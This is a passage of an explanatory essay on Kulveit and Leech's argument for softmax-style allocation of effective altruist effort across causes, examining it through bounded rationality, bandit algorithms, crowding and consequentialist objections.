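# "We can do better than argmax": Kulveit and Leech on spreading effort across causes

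## What Kulveit and Leech proposed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, using evidence and explicit estimates to decide how. Much of their debate is about cause prioritisation, the choice among problems such as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. In October 2022, Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech argued in *We can do better than argmax*, a post on the movement's main online forum, that such a community should not put all its effort into its top-ranked cause, even when all its members agree on the ranking. They proposed dividing effort by a rule modelled on softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into a list of shares.

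The movement's usual measure is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours is the movement's best-known careers-advice organisation, and its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

Few people can estimate the expected value of work on a whole cause directly, so effective altruists usually break it into importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours helped to quantify it. Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already receives.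 Suppose solving a problem is worth 1,000 units, doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 100 people now work on it. One more person raises the effort by 1%, which solves about 0.1% of the problem and is worth 1 unit. If 1,000 people already worked on it, one more would add only 0.1 units.

Argmax returns the option with the highest score. Given causes worth 3, 2 and 1, it returns the first, and it would do the same if the scores were 3, 2.99 and 1. A common way of using ITN estimates is to score a few dozen causes from experts' best guesses, rank them, and give massive resources to the top one. Kulveit and Leech call this argmax prioritisation. They think it is far better than doing whatever one's teachers recommended or whatever polls well, but they object that people use it to run a whole community.

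The idea was Kulveit's, and Leech wrote almost all of the post. According to the profile *Jan Kulveit* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Kulveit has a doctorate in physics, worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and co-founded ACS, a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs. Leech, who founded the research consultancy Arb, was a doctoral student in AI at Bristol at the time.

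Their post opens with a line from *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, an essay that Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had published a month earlier, in September. Karnofsky warned that anyone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else to it, which is a terrible idea unless the thing is exactly right. Effective altruists maximise "good", which they can neither define nor measure reliably. He thought the movement mostly escaped the danger because its members were moderate people, whose writings were "much more one-dimensional and 'maximizy' than their actions". He also thought the argument that a correct maximiser would value honesty and keeping options open was unlikely to convince enough people to keep the rest in check. Kulveit and Leech also discuss the gap between talk and action, but they criticise only the procedure for pursuing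 the goal, whereas Karnofsky fears that the goal itself is wrong.

### When picking the top cause works

Kulveit and Leech set three conditions for argmax prioritisation. The resources must be marginal, the estimates must not be changing fast, and the chooser must already understand the whole range of possible actions.

Marginal allocation means deciding where one more unit of money or work should go while treating everyone else's effort as given. Total allocation means deciding how to divide a large share of all available resources. The difference matters because returns diminish, so each further unit put into a cause achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' career guide, *How to make a difference*, gives the example of the charity Malaria Consortium, which sends treatments first to places with the most malaria and the least medicine. As it raises more money, it moves on to places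 with less malaria, where the same sum saves fewer lives. Someone giving $1,000 can ignore this, since the gift is too small to push the charity from one region to the next. A health ministry dividing a national budget has to know how quickly returns fall in every programme it funds. In Kulveit and Leech's terms, the small donor needs to know only the local slope of the returns curve, while the ministry needs to know its whole shape.

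Global health, where effective altruists first used the method, roughly meets the conditions. The typical chooser is a single donor. Researchers have studied the field intensively for a long time, so estimates change slowly and few large options remain unknown. Kulveit and Leech add that results vary widely among health charities, and that concentrating on the top options loses less when a few do far more good than the rest. They concede that uncertainty about the exact ranking is a problem even here. They object to using the method in fields where choosers are large, options appear and vanish, and nobody has a full list.

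### Crowding, stuckness and flickering

Kulveit and Leech call it "monomania" when everyone follows the same ranking without coordinating and all the resources flow to one cause. Returns then fall, and they fall faster if the field lacks what newcomers need, such as mentors and operations staff. The chosen cause will also be a poor fit for most people.

Kulveit and Leech also describe a harm to honesty. They say people who work outside the top cause feel they must show that their own cause is secretly the top one. Some adjust their beliefs to fit, for instance by persuading themselves that advanced AI is further off than they would otherwise think. Others argue about exactly how crowded AI alignment is, or appeal to worldview diversification, the practice of splitting a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks. Kulveit and Leech call this last principle ad hoc, though a footnote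 softens the charge. They don't survey or count such cases. They also say that effective altruists do spread their resources, so the damage they allege is mainly to what people feel obliged to say and whom they admire.

Their next complaint is that argmax can leave people stuck. Someone who assumes that the list of causes is complete and the estimates are good enough has no reason to explore. The community can then settle on a cause that is better than similar ones while a better one goes unexamined. Effective altruists do search for an undiscovered "Cause X", but Kulveit and Leech see this as a patch on a method that leaves out exploration. In their experience, existing frameworks treat the value of information (the expected gain from learning something that could improve later choices) as an afterthought.

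Another problem is flickering. When two causes score almost the same, a small piece of news can reverse their order, and people who follow the ranking strictly will retrain and move, perhaps more than once. Kulveit and Leech say they have seen people lose years this way, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately built inertia into its funding pledges to withstand such swings. This evidence is personal and unquantified, but the rankings are certainly imprecise enough for such reversals to happen. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, a gap of three points or fewer is a close call, so one cause can look 30 times better than another without being clearly ahead.

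An appendix to the post ties this looseness to the optimizer's curse: whoever picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. Kulveit and Leech argue that spreading resources at least ensures that the true best option gets something. A commenter replied that the curse is a reason to trust the top estimate less, which does not by itself favour supporting several causes. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If the top option is still the best bet after correcting its estimate, there has to be some further reason to fund the second-best one, such as diminishing returns or the chance to learn something.

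### The softmax rule

Softmax gives each option a share proportional to the exponential of its estimated value divided by a temperature, *T*. For *n* causes with values v₁ to vₙ:

share of cause i = exp(vᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(v₁/T) + exp(v₂/T) + … + exp(vₙ/T)]

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Take three causes worth 3, 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. The first cause gets 20.1 out of 30.2, or 67%. Other temperatures leave the order of the causes unchanged but alter the gaps (rows may not add to exactly 100 because of rounding):

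| Temperature | Cause worth 3 | Cause worth 2 | Cause worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At a very high temperature, each cause gets close to a third of the total. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly everything goes to the first cause, and softmax approaches argmax.

Kulveit and Leech introduce softmax with the example of choosing a restaurant. A diner who follows argmax eats at the best one every night, while a diner who follows softmax might go there 70% of the time, to the second best 20% of the time, and to the third 5%. The percentages are illustrative, and they leave the derivation of softmax from limits on reasoning to other work. They use softmax's temperature to represent how uncertain the chooser is, and therefore how much exploring is worthwhile.

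This suggests starting at a high temperature, with substantial weight on every option, then observing the results and lowering the temperature as knowledge accumulates, so that the allocation gradually approaches argmax. The post gives no formula for the rate of cooling and no estimate of the right temperature for any cause. Kulveit and Leech say only that in real life every cause lies somewhere between the extremes.

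Kulveit and Leech intend this schedule for the community as a whole. They don't propose that individuals choose careers at random or split their working weeks 67–24–9. If the community's shares are right, some people should be working on the second and third causes, and they need not pretend that their cause is the first. The restaurant example obscures this point because it involves one diner over many nights. Two weeks after publication, a comment from the authors' side conceded that the post needed separate sections on individual and collective choice.

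The post's answer on flickering has the same confusion of levels. The questioner in the FAQ assumes that a high temperature brings softmax close to argmax and that a low one produces a lot of movement, which is the opposite of what the formula gives. Kulveit and Leech do not correct this. They admit that their account is vague, ask the reader to assume a middling temperature, and say that individuals will switch less because everyone recognises that some stickiness is good for the community.

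Suppose that two causes score 2.05 and 2.00, and that news then reverses the scores. Under argmax, everybody has to switch causes. Softmax at temperature 1 lowers the first cause's share from about 51.2% to 48.8%, so only one person in 40 has to switch. At temperature 0.01, the share drops from over 99% to under 1%, so almost everyone has to switch again. The formula also sets only the total share for each cause, not who works on it. If every member drew a new cause each year using the probabilities at temperature 1, about half would move each year even without any news. The stickiness has to come from a separate norm, which the post supplies by advising people who have already explored several causes to think twice about switching.

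Kulveit and Leech also urge people to look for new causes, and for new approaches within old ones, with a clear conscience. They want the community to praise those who do so, and to stop reserving its highest status for the top-ranked career. They do not expect readers to calculate anything, and say that one could replace "argmax" with "all-in" and "softmax" with "smooth" without losing the gist. When asked whether the mathematics is merely a way to give people permission to be sensible, they place the post somewhere between a methodology and "a bid to shift social reality".

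### Kulveit's Covid work

Kulveit and Leech's example of the approach is Kulveit's response to Covid-19, which they recount in *Experimental longtermism*. He left AI alignment work for a full year to work on the pandemic. In February 2020, none of the conditions for argmax prioritisation held. Nobody could confidently estimate the importance, tractability or neglectedness of most actions, Kulveit did not know most of the options, and an adviser could hope to influence how a whole government divided its resources. He therefore kept re-estimating his options and gave extra weight to what each would teach him. Kulveit and Leech call this a softmax heuristic.

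They also think that a broad range of measures was needed against Covid. In some crises one measure has most of the effect, but in others the effects multiply, so a failure in one measure makes the rest less effective. Suppose control of an epidemic depends on testing, tracing and isolation, which work at 90%, 90% and 20% of their potential. Together they achieve about 16% of their full effect. Perfecting testing raises this only to 18%, while bringing isolation up to 90% raises it to 73%. Kulveit and Leech put Covid policy closer to the multiplicative case, and cite Taiwan as a country that did well by doing many things at once.

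Kulveit's own account, *What we tried*, describes a broad portfolio: a public forecasting website, research on which restrictions worked, advice to a vaccine manufacturer, and help with the Czech government's contact tracing and its automatic system for adjusting restrictions. When a team at Imperial College London published an influential estimate of the effect of restrictions, Kulveit's group considered abandoning its own model but kept going and published the result in *Science*. It did abandon a database of government measures after an Oxford team released a similar one, and Kulveit was later unsure that this had been wise. The advice on where to hold vaccine trials looked excellent beforehand but made little difference, because so many places had plenty of infections.

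This anecdote does not test softmax. Kulveit set no temperature and calculated no shares, and the judgement that the approach went well is his own. Nobody can compare his year with that of a similar adviser who backed a single best option. Czechia's results would not show whether the approach worked either, because he had little influence over the first wave, and the country then went through several health ministers who differed in how much outside advice they wanted.

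### What the authors grant to maximisers

Kulveit and Leech do not dispute that expected value is the right ideal. They grant that people with all the necessary knowledge and perfect coordination would lose nothing by maximising it. Such people would account for crowding, personal fit and the value of exploring, and would spread out as far as was useful. Kulveit and Leech call this enlightened argmax. Their objection is that most effective altruists cannot do that calculation well and so borrow the answer from a few central estimators. Many, they say, simply take 80,000 Hours' top cause and add a little noise for personal fit.

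## Whether softmax is a sound rule for people with limited knowledge

The case for softmax has to rest on the limits of what real people can work out. In the comments on the post, Kulveit and Leech's side appealed to a theory of bounded rationality, meaning decision-making by agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) sets out this theory, and softmax can be derived from it in a few lines.

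### The price of thinking

An agent starts with a prior Q, the probabilities with which it would pick each option before giving the matter any thought. Deliberation turns Q into a new set of probabilities, P. The agent chooses P to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The first sum is expected value, with U(x) standing for the value of option x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, which is zero if the agent sticks to its prior and grows as the agent moves away from it. The factor 1/α sets how much value is subtracted per unit of divergence, so a large α means that thinking takes little effort.

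Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm by treating deliberation as a search in which an agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If each draw hits with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. They require the search effort to depend only on p, to fall as p rises, and to add up over stages, so that halving the set of options twice takes as much effort as cutting it to a quarter in one step. The logarithm is the only continuous function that meets these conditions.

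To find the best P, set the derivative for each P(x) equal to the same constant, since the probabilities must sum to 1. This gives U(x) − (1/α)(log[P(x)/Q(x)] + 1) = constant, which rearranges to

P(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is the total of the numerators over all options. If Q is equal for all options, this is softmax with a temperature of 1/α.

In the earlier example, the causes are worth 3, 2 and 1, with equal priors and α = 1. Putting everything on the first cause gives an expected value of 3, or 1.90 after subtracting 1.10 for deliberation. Picking at random requires no deliberation and gives 2. The softmax probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% give an expected value of 2.58, minus 0.27 for deliberation. The resulting 2.31 is the highest that any set of probabilities can give. Ortega and Braun had already derived the same rule from similar axioms in *Thermodynamics as a theory of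 decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). In their example, an antelope that tried to compare every escape route would be caught by a predator before it finished.

This answers the objection that softmax is arbitrary, but it doesn't prove enough to support the post's argument. Softmax is optimal only for this objective, and Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that one can always construct an objective that makes a given policy optimal. Someone who doubts that this objective correctly accounts for the effort of thinking about causes has no reason to accept the result.

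The theory also describes one agent making one random choice. The agent can choose by drawing options from Q and accepting each with a probability that rises with its value. If it aims for a value of 3, it always accepts the first cause, accepts the second 37% of the time and the third 14%, and needs about two draws on average. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are, which is a great advantage when the list has a million entries. Effective altruists choose among a few dozen causes and can look at every one, but they lack reliable estimates. Ortega and colleagues extend the theory to an agent's distrust of its own model, but they represent every limitation with a single number, α.

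The objective also gives a group no reason to spread out. If 1,000 people each deliberated alone in this way, their choices would come close to softmax shares, because many of them would stop at an option that was good enough. But if one of them established that the first cause was worth 3 and told the others, they would all do better by choosing it, since the objective has no term for diminishing returns. Copying a reliable ranking saves everyone else the effort of thinking, but Kulveit and Leech regard such copying as part of the problem.

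### Following the leader

One sympathetic reader commented that a tutorial linked from the post introduced softmax as a model of sub-optimal choice, and asked for a better justification. Another commenter offered one from online learning, which studies methods for making repeated decisions and learning along the way. In each round, the learner divides its weight among several options and then sees how all of them did. The "follow the leader" rule puts all the weight on the option with the best record so far.

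An adversary can exploit a learner that always backs the leading option. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives an example with two options whose rewards alternate. Option A yields 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while B yields 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. After the first round A leads, so the learner backs A and gets nothing while B yields 1. B then leads, so the learner switches to B in the round when A yields 1. Over 100 rounds A yields 49.5 and B yields 50, but the learner gets at most 0.5. Its regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start, is about 50.

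The remedy is to reward the learner for spreading its weights. It picks the weights that maximise the total payoff they would have earned so far plus a multiple of their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. With an equal prior, this is the same maximisation as before, so the answer is again softmax, now applied to accumulated payoffs. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) states this equivalence for the method known as exponential or multiplicative weights. At a temperature of 10, the learner in the example never puts more than 51.25% on the leader. It earns about 48.5 over the 100 rounds, so its regret is only 1.5.

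The guarantee is general. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version in which expected regret over T rounds with K options is at most √(T ln K). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The argument, though, has three weaknesses as a defence of spreading effort across causes. First, it assumes that the learner sees how well every option would have done, but nobody finds out each year what the neglected causes would have achieved. The commenter acknowledged this, adding that a modified method works when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. Second, following the leader is dangerous when an adversary sets the payoffs, but it works very well when they are independent draws from fixed distributions, and no adversary sets the payoffs from fighting malaria to thwart donors.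 Third, regret compares the learner with the best single option. The theorem guarantees that a learner who spreads its weight will do almost as well as one who put everything on the right cause from the beginning, but it does not show that a mixture is better in itself.

### Softmax as a way to explore

A community learns mainly about the causes it works on. The standard model of that problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each arm pays out at random around an average that the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. It has to try the arms to find the best one, but it gives up some expected payoff whenever it pulls a worse one. The total given up is called regret. With good methods, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner's average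 loss per round does not shrink as it gains experience.

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) analysed a rule that applies softmax to each arm's average payoff so far and lowers the temperature over time, which is very close to the rule in the post. The paper proved that no schedule that steadily lowers the temperature does well on every problem.

If the temperature falls slowly, the learner wastes pulls on worse arms. Suppose two arms' average rewards differ by 0.1, and the temperature in round t is 1/(2 ln t). Even a learner who knew both averages exactly would pull the worse arm 20% of the time in round 1,000 and 6% of the time in round 1,000,000.

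If the temperature falls faster than that from the start, the learner can get stuck on the worse arm. In the example behind Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' first theorem, one arm always pays 0.5, while the other pays either 1 or 0 and is better on average. The learner tries each arm once. If the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, its first pull pays nothing 40% of the time, leaving it with an average of 0. With a temperature of 1/(4 ln t) in round t, the chance of pulling it again is then 1 in 10 in round 3, 1 in 101 in round 10 and 1 in 10,001 in round 100. These chances shrink so fast that, after such a start, the learner has a 68% probability of never trying the better arm again. It therefore stays with the worse arm for ever in about 27% of all runs.

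Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a schedule that avoids both failures. It holds the temperature constant for a set period and then lowers it over time. But setting this schedule requires knowing the number of rounds and how far the best arm is ahead of the next, which is much of what the learner is trying to find out.

Their better repair changes the rule itself. Softmax is equivalent to adding random noise of the same scale to every arm's average and picking the highest total. They divide each arm's noise by the square root of the number of times it has been pulled, so an arm pulled 100 times gets a tenth as much noise as an arm pulled once. Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, instead add short periods in which the learner tries every arm equally often. Both repairs compensate for the lack of any term in the softmax formula for how much anyone knows about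 an option. Without such a term, a cause with decades of research behind it and a cause that somebody assessed in an afternoon get equal shares if their estimates are equal.

Thompson sampling accounts for this from the start. The learner keeps a probability distribution for the value of each arm, draws one plausible value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An untested arm has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even if its average looks mediocre. Kulveit and Leech liken worldview diversification to Thompson sampling. But somebody has to supply and update the distributions, which *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes as difficult in practice.

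Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, proved that cooled softmax has close to the lowest possible regret when there are many arms and plenty of them are nearly as good as the best. A stray pull then usually lands on another good arm. In their simulations with 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, softmax had a regret of 398, against 444 for Thompson sampling. With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, regret was 604 for softmax, 102 for Thompson sampling and 1,056 for naive argmax, which always pulls the arm with the best record. So softmax can improve on naive argmax and still be far from the best method available. Cause prioritisation looks more like the case with 20 arms, since the list is short and many effective altruists expect a few causes to be much better than the rest.

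Holding the temperature constant would prevent the lock-in. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) notes that if values lie between 0 and 1, softmax at temperature 1 never cuts an option below 37% of its prior share. The learner therefore keeps trying even the worst option long after it has enough evidence to drop it.

Another softmax method adjusts a learned preference for each arm after every pull, instead of using average payoffs. Mei and colleagues proved that it eventually settles on the best arm. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) showed that its regret grows no faster than roughly the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds if the adjustments are small enough. But here too, the learner does not know the right setting, because the safe size depends on the square of the gap between the best arm and the next.

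The results look more favourable if the goal is to match softmax shares. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, showed that a learner with only this goal needs hardly any deliberate exploration. This doesn't much help a community that wants to do the most good. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied learners that maximise reward minus a penalty for diverging from a prior, and warn that a method can do well on that objective without achieving the best ordinary regret.

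### From one learner to a community

All these theorems concern a single learner who makes one choice per round. If a community of 1,000 people divided itself by the probabilities in the lock-in example, about 100 of them would still be on the better arm in round 3, and their results would correct the bad first impression. A large group is therefore in less danger of this lock-in than an individual, as long as it learns the results of its work. For many causes it doesn't. Someone who spends ten years trying to prevent an engineered pandemic may never learn whether one would have happened. The basic bandit model also assumes that each arm's average payoff stays fixed however often the learner pulls it, whereas causes change, and returns diminish as more people work on them. The specific schedules and regret bounds are therefore of little use to a community. The missing term for how much anyone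 knows about each cause matters as much to a group as to an individual.

Under certain conditions, a single learner can handle this trade-off exactly by choosing the option with the highest Gittins index. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would be just as attractive as trying the option with the freedom to stop. For example, an untested option might be equally likely to pay 1 in every round or 0 in every round, so that one trial reveals which. Its expected payoff is 0.5 per round. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, its index is 0.91, because a learner who gets 0 can stop after one round. The option is therefore worth trying even if the alternative is a certain 0.9 per round, but softmax applied to the expected payoffs would give the safe option the larger share at every temperature.

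The Gittins rule is itself an argmax, since it chooses the option with the highest index. It explores without randomness because the index already includes the value of learning. The authors later wrote that the post should at least have mentioned the index, which is optimal, whereas softmax is "highly principled suboptimal cope". By "principled" they meant only that softmax has a short derivation from something fundamental, such as entropy.

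Another commenter would not call a rule principled unless someone had proved it at least approximately optimal, and was equally unimpressed by the index as practical advice. The index describes what a careful maximiser would do under certain assumptions, but it does not make the calculation any easier. It is optimal when the options are independent. When they are not, it can fail, and finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general. Causes do depend on one another, since they share staff, funders and ideas. The concession still matters, because it leaves softmax as a rough substitute for a calculation that people cannot do, to be judged by whether it gives sensible answers.

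### What the shares depend on

Softmax's shares depend heavily on the units used to measure value. If causes worth 3, 2 and 1 are worth 30, 20 and 10 on another scale, the first cause's share at temperature 1 rises from 67% to 99.995%. Raising the temperature to 10 restores the old shares, so a temperature is meaningless without fixed units. Switching to a logarithmic scale, like the one 80,000 Hours uses for its scores, changes the rule itself. For causes worth 100, 10 and 1, softmax at temperature 1 gives the first almost everything, but it gives 90%, 9% and 1% if applied to the natural logarithms of those values. In the theory of Ortega and colleagues, α fixes the scale by setting how much value deliberation must add to be worthwhile, but neither the post nor its comments estimate this for any cause. A commenter concluded that the specific shares are "pretty unprincipled" unless there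 is feedback to tune them.

The shares also depend on how people draw up the list of causes. Two equally valuable causes get 50% each. If someone divides one of them into two parts, say natural and engineered pandemics, and each part is as valuable as the original cause, the list has three equal options and pandemics as a whole get 67%. Advocates of a cause could therefore raise its share by subdividing it. The full formula can correct for this with the prior Q, which the version in the post leaves out. If each part of the divided cause gets a prior of 25% and the other cause keeps 50%, the shares return to 50/50. But someone has to decide which entries belong together and how much prior weight each group deserves, and at high temperatures that decision largely determines the shares.

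The post is also unclear about what the shares should track. Its summary recommends allocating resources "by confidence", but its explanation of softmax bases the weights on how good each option seems, which is a different rule. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 10 and another 9. Sharing by confidence, in proportion to the probability that each option is best, gives the first option everything, while softmax at temperature 1 splits the resources 73/27. If the options are a certain 10 and a 40% chance of 25, their expected values are equal, so softmax gives 50/50, while sharing by confidence gives 60% to the certain option and 40% to the gamble.

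Sharing by confidence has some appeal because it needs no temperature and does not change with the units. It might also happen without a planner. One commenter suggested that the community would get close to the best outcome if each member backed their own top cause and the share backing each cause matched its probability of being best. That match is unlikely if, as Kulveit and Leech say, many people take their top cause from 80,000 Hours.

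A more serious problem is that sharing by confidence ignores how bad an option might be. A commenter illustrated this with three options. Option A has a 40% chance of being the best, worth c, and a 35% chance of being the worst, worth −c. For B the chances are 35% and 30%, and for C they are 5% and zero. Otherwise an option is worth nothing, so all three have the same expected value, 5% of c, and softmax gives them equal shares. Sharing by confidence gives A 50%, B 44% and C 6%, although A and B could easily do great harm and C could not. If C's chance of being best rose to 6%, it would have the highest expected value, but its share would rise only to 7%.

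Thompson sampling also chooses options by their chance of being best, but it does so repeatedly, so a learner who finds that A is harmful will soon stop choosing it. This doesn't help if the harm is irreversible or takes decades to show. The commenter thought that some of the most influential interventions might be of this kind, because they reduce one existential risk but increase another.

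## The reply that careful maximising already spreads effort

The maximisers' case starts from an argument against spreading at all. In *Giving your all*, a Slate article, Landsburg (1997) argued that people who give for the sake of the recipients should give everything to one charity. Suppose a donor plans to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger mentions giving $100 to CARE, the donor won't conclude that CARE no longer needs the money. The donor's own $100 does no more for CARE than the stranger's, so it is no better a reason to switch tomorrow. Investors are right to diversify because one purchase of technology shares can largely meet a portfolio's need for them, whereas a $100 gift barely reduces world hunger.

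The mathematics is short. Let U(x, y) be the good done when two charities have budgets x and y. Small gifts of a and b add approximately

a × ∂U/∂x + b × ∂U/∂y

where each derivative is the good done by one more dollar. If a + b is fixed, this is largest when the whole sum goes to the charity with the larger derivative. *The one charity theorem*, a short online proof of the same result, adds that uncertainty about the charities makes no difference, because it can be folded into U. Only an exact tie leaves the donor free to split.

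The argument holds only while the gift is too small to noticeably change the value of the next dollar. If a charity's good grows with the logarithm of its budget, giving $100 to a charity with $10 million lowers that value by 0.001%, while giving $10 million halves it. According to Econlib (2008), a donor would have to be extremely wealthy and extremely generous to turn the most important cause into the second most important. Governments and large foundations can do that, and so can 100,000 small donors who all follow the same advice, even though each is right to ignore any one of the others.

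### Crowding

Suppose 100 people are divided between two causes, and x people in the first and y in the second produce a value of 10 ln x + ln y. One more person adds about 10/x in the first cause or 1/y in the second. The total is highest when these are equal, so x is ten times y and the split is about 91 to 9. Maximising expected value gives this split without using a temperature or randomness.

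People can reach the same split by each joining whichever cause currently gains more from one extra person. With 80 people in the first cause and 20 in the second, an extra person adds 0.125 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so newcomers should join the first. At 95 and 5, an extra person adds 0.105 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so they should join the second. Everyone here follows argmax, but applies it to the current gains. If they all use a fixed list that scores the first cause 10 and the second 1, all 100 join the first. Softmax on the same scores at temperature 1 barely improves on this, giving the first cause 99.99% of the people and the second about a hundredth of a person.

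The ITN framework already includes neglectedness, so a cause's score should fall as people join it. The mistake in this example is that people ignore this crowding and keep following the ranking after the numbers behind it have changed.

A careful maximiser can even arrive at softmax. Softmax at temperature 1, applied to the natural logarithms of the weights 10 and 1, gives shares of 10/11 and 1/11, which is exactly the best split. More generally, if the value of one more person falls in proportion to 1/x^γ, where x is the number already working on the cause, returns diminish faster when γ is larger. The best shares are then proportional to each weight raised to the power 1/γ, which is softmax applied to the logarithms at temperature γ. With γ at 0.5 the split is 99 to 1, and with γ at 2 it is 76 to 24. But the temperature here measures how fast returns diminish, whereas Kulveit and Leech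 use it for uncertainty and lower it as knowledge grows. Learning more about a cause does not change how fast its returns diminish, so this derivation gives no reason to lower the temperature towards argmax.

The logarithm exaggerates the damage by making an empty cause infinitely bad. Using 10 ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) avoids this. The best split is then 92 and 8, and putting everyone in the first cause still achieves 97% of the maximum. If the weights are 10 and 9, the best split is 53 and 47, and putting everyone in the first cause achieves only 62%. Following the ranking therefore does little harm when one cause is far ahead, but a great deal when the two are close. A commenter on the post similarly argued that a cause ten times as effective as another at the margin might have to grow roughly tenfold relative to it before the two are equally effective.

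### The price of anarchy

Two weeks after publication, the authors' side said that the post needed to discuss the price of anarchy. In game theory, this is the ratio of the best total a group could achieve by coordinating to the worst total at which it could settle if everyone chose alone. A group has settled when nobody can do better by switching. If the ratio is 1, the group loses nothing by not coordinating.

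In the crowding example, the price of anarchy is 1, apart from rounding to whole people, as long as everyone cares only about the total, because at any split other than the best one, someone can raise the total by moving. But if people care mainly about status, and status goes to those who work on the top-ranked cause, everyone settles in that cause. In the version with 1 added to each number, the price of anarchy is then 1.03 for weights of 10 and 1, and 1.62 for weights of 10 and 9. A new formula for the shares would not help here unless the community also changed what it admires, and Kulveit and Leech do ask for that change.

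Even people who care only about the total can go wrong if they choose at the same moment. Suppose 20 newcomers find 95 people in the first cause and 5 in the second. Each sees that one more person would add more in the second, and if all of them join it, the split becomes 95 and 25. The best split of 120 people is 109 and 11, so 14 newcomers should have joined the first cause. They could have come close without talking to one another if each had picked the first cause with 70% probability. This supports choosing by shares, but the right shares depend on each cause's returns and current headcount.

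### Choosing how to choose

The philosopher Michael Plant asked in the comments why the failure of naive argmax was not just a reason to use non-naive argmax. He compared the post to a familiar objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Critics say consequentialism would require people to kill someone and harvest the organs, and consequentialists reply that only a naive version would.

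Kulveit and Leech concede much of this, since their "enlightened argmax" is not naive. They say that someone with the right skills or local opportunities may do far more good outside the top cause than in it, and is still maximising. They also accept that one can always rescue argmax by "going meta" and looking for the best way of making decisions instead of the best action. On this reading, their complaint is that effective altruists maximise over careers when they should maximise over decision procedures and community portfolios.

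Kulveit and Leech do not think this reply is enough, because people who cannot do the calculation copy a published ranking, which cannot account for each reader's skills or for what other readers will do after seeing it. That is a good reason to want a simpler rule, but it does not show that the rule should be softmax. One commenter asked whether softmax comes closer to enlightened argmax than a direct attempt to approximate it would, and Kulveit and Leech never made the comparison. In the crowding example, rough estimates of headcount and relative importance are enough to get near 91 and 9.

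Central estimators could also publish target shares instead of a ranking. Kulveit and Leech suggest something similar in saying that prioritisation should start from a model of the world, including its uncertainties and room for missing options, and end with a set of weights over causes. A maximiser can accept all of that but calculate the weights differently.

Another commenter cited Toby Ord's doctoral thesis, *Beyond action*, as a tight argument for enlightened argmax. Ord takes up an old utilitarian reply to the charge that consequentialism defeats itself because people who adopt it would bring about bad outcomes. The reply is that consequentialism requires people to use whatever decision procedure, and have whatever motives, lead to the best outcome, which need not mean calculating naively before every act. Ord develops this into global consequentialism, which, according to Ord's *How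 to be a consequentialist about everything*, assesses acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences. A community could therefore adopt a rule such as "don't change cause on small news" because the rule does more good than case-by-case calculation, even if it sometimes keeps people working on the wrong cause.

Philosophers disagree about whether this requires a new theory. In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley argues that a theory that judges only acts can express the same judgements. In his example, a doctor called Sarah kills one healthy person to save five patients, and this is the best act available. Global consequentialists can approve of the act and still condemn her ruthless motives. Thornley replies that the killing is evidence that Sarah has acted wrongly at other times and will do so again, since ruthless people usually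 do harm. An act consequentialist can also tell people to develop better motives or adopt better procedures, because doing so is an act. Either view allows a maximiser to choose softmax as a procedure if it leads to better results than the alternatives. Whether it does is an empirical question, and nobody in the thread offered evidence that it does.

### What the optimizer's curse does to the ranking

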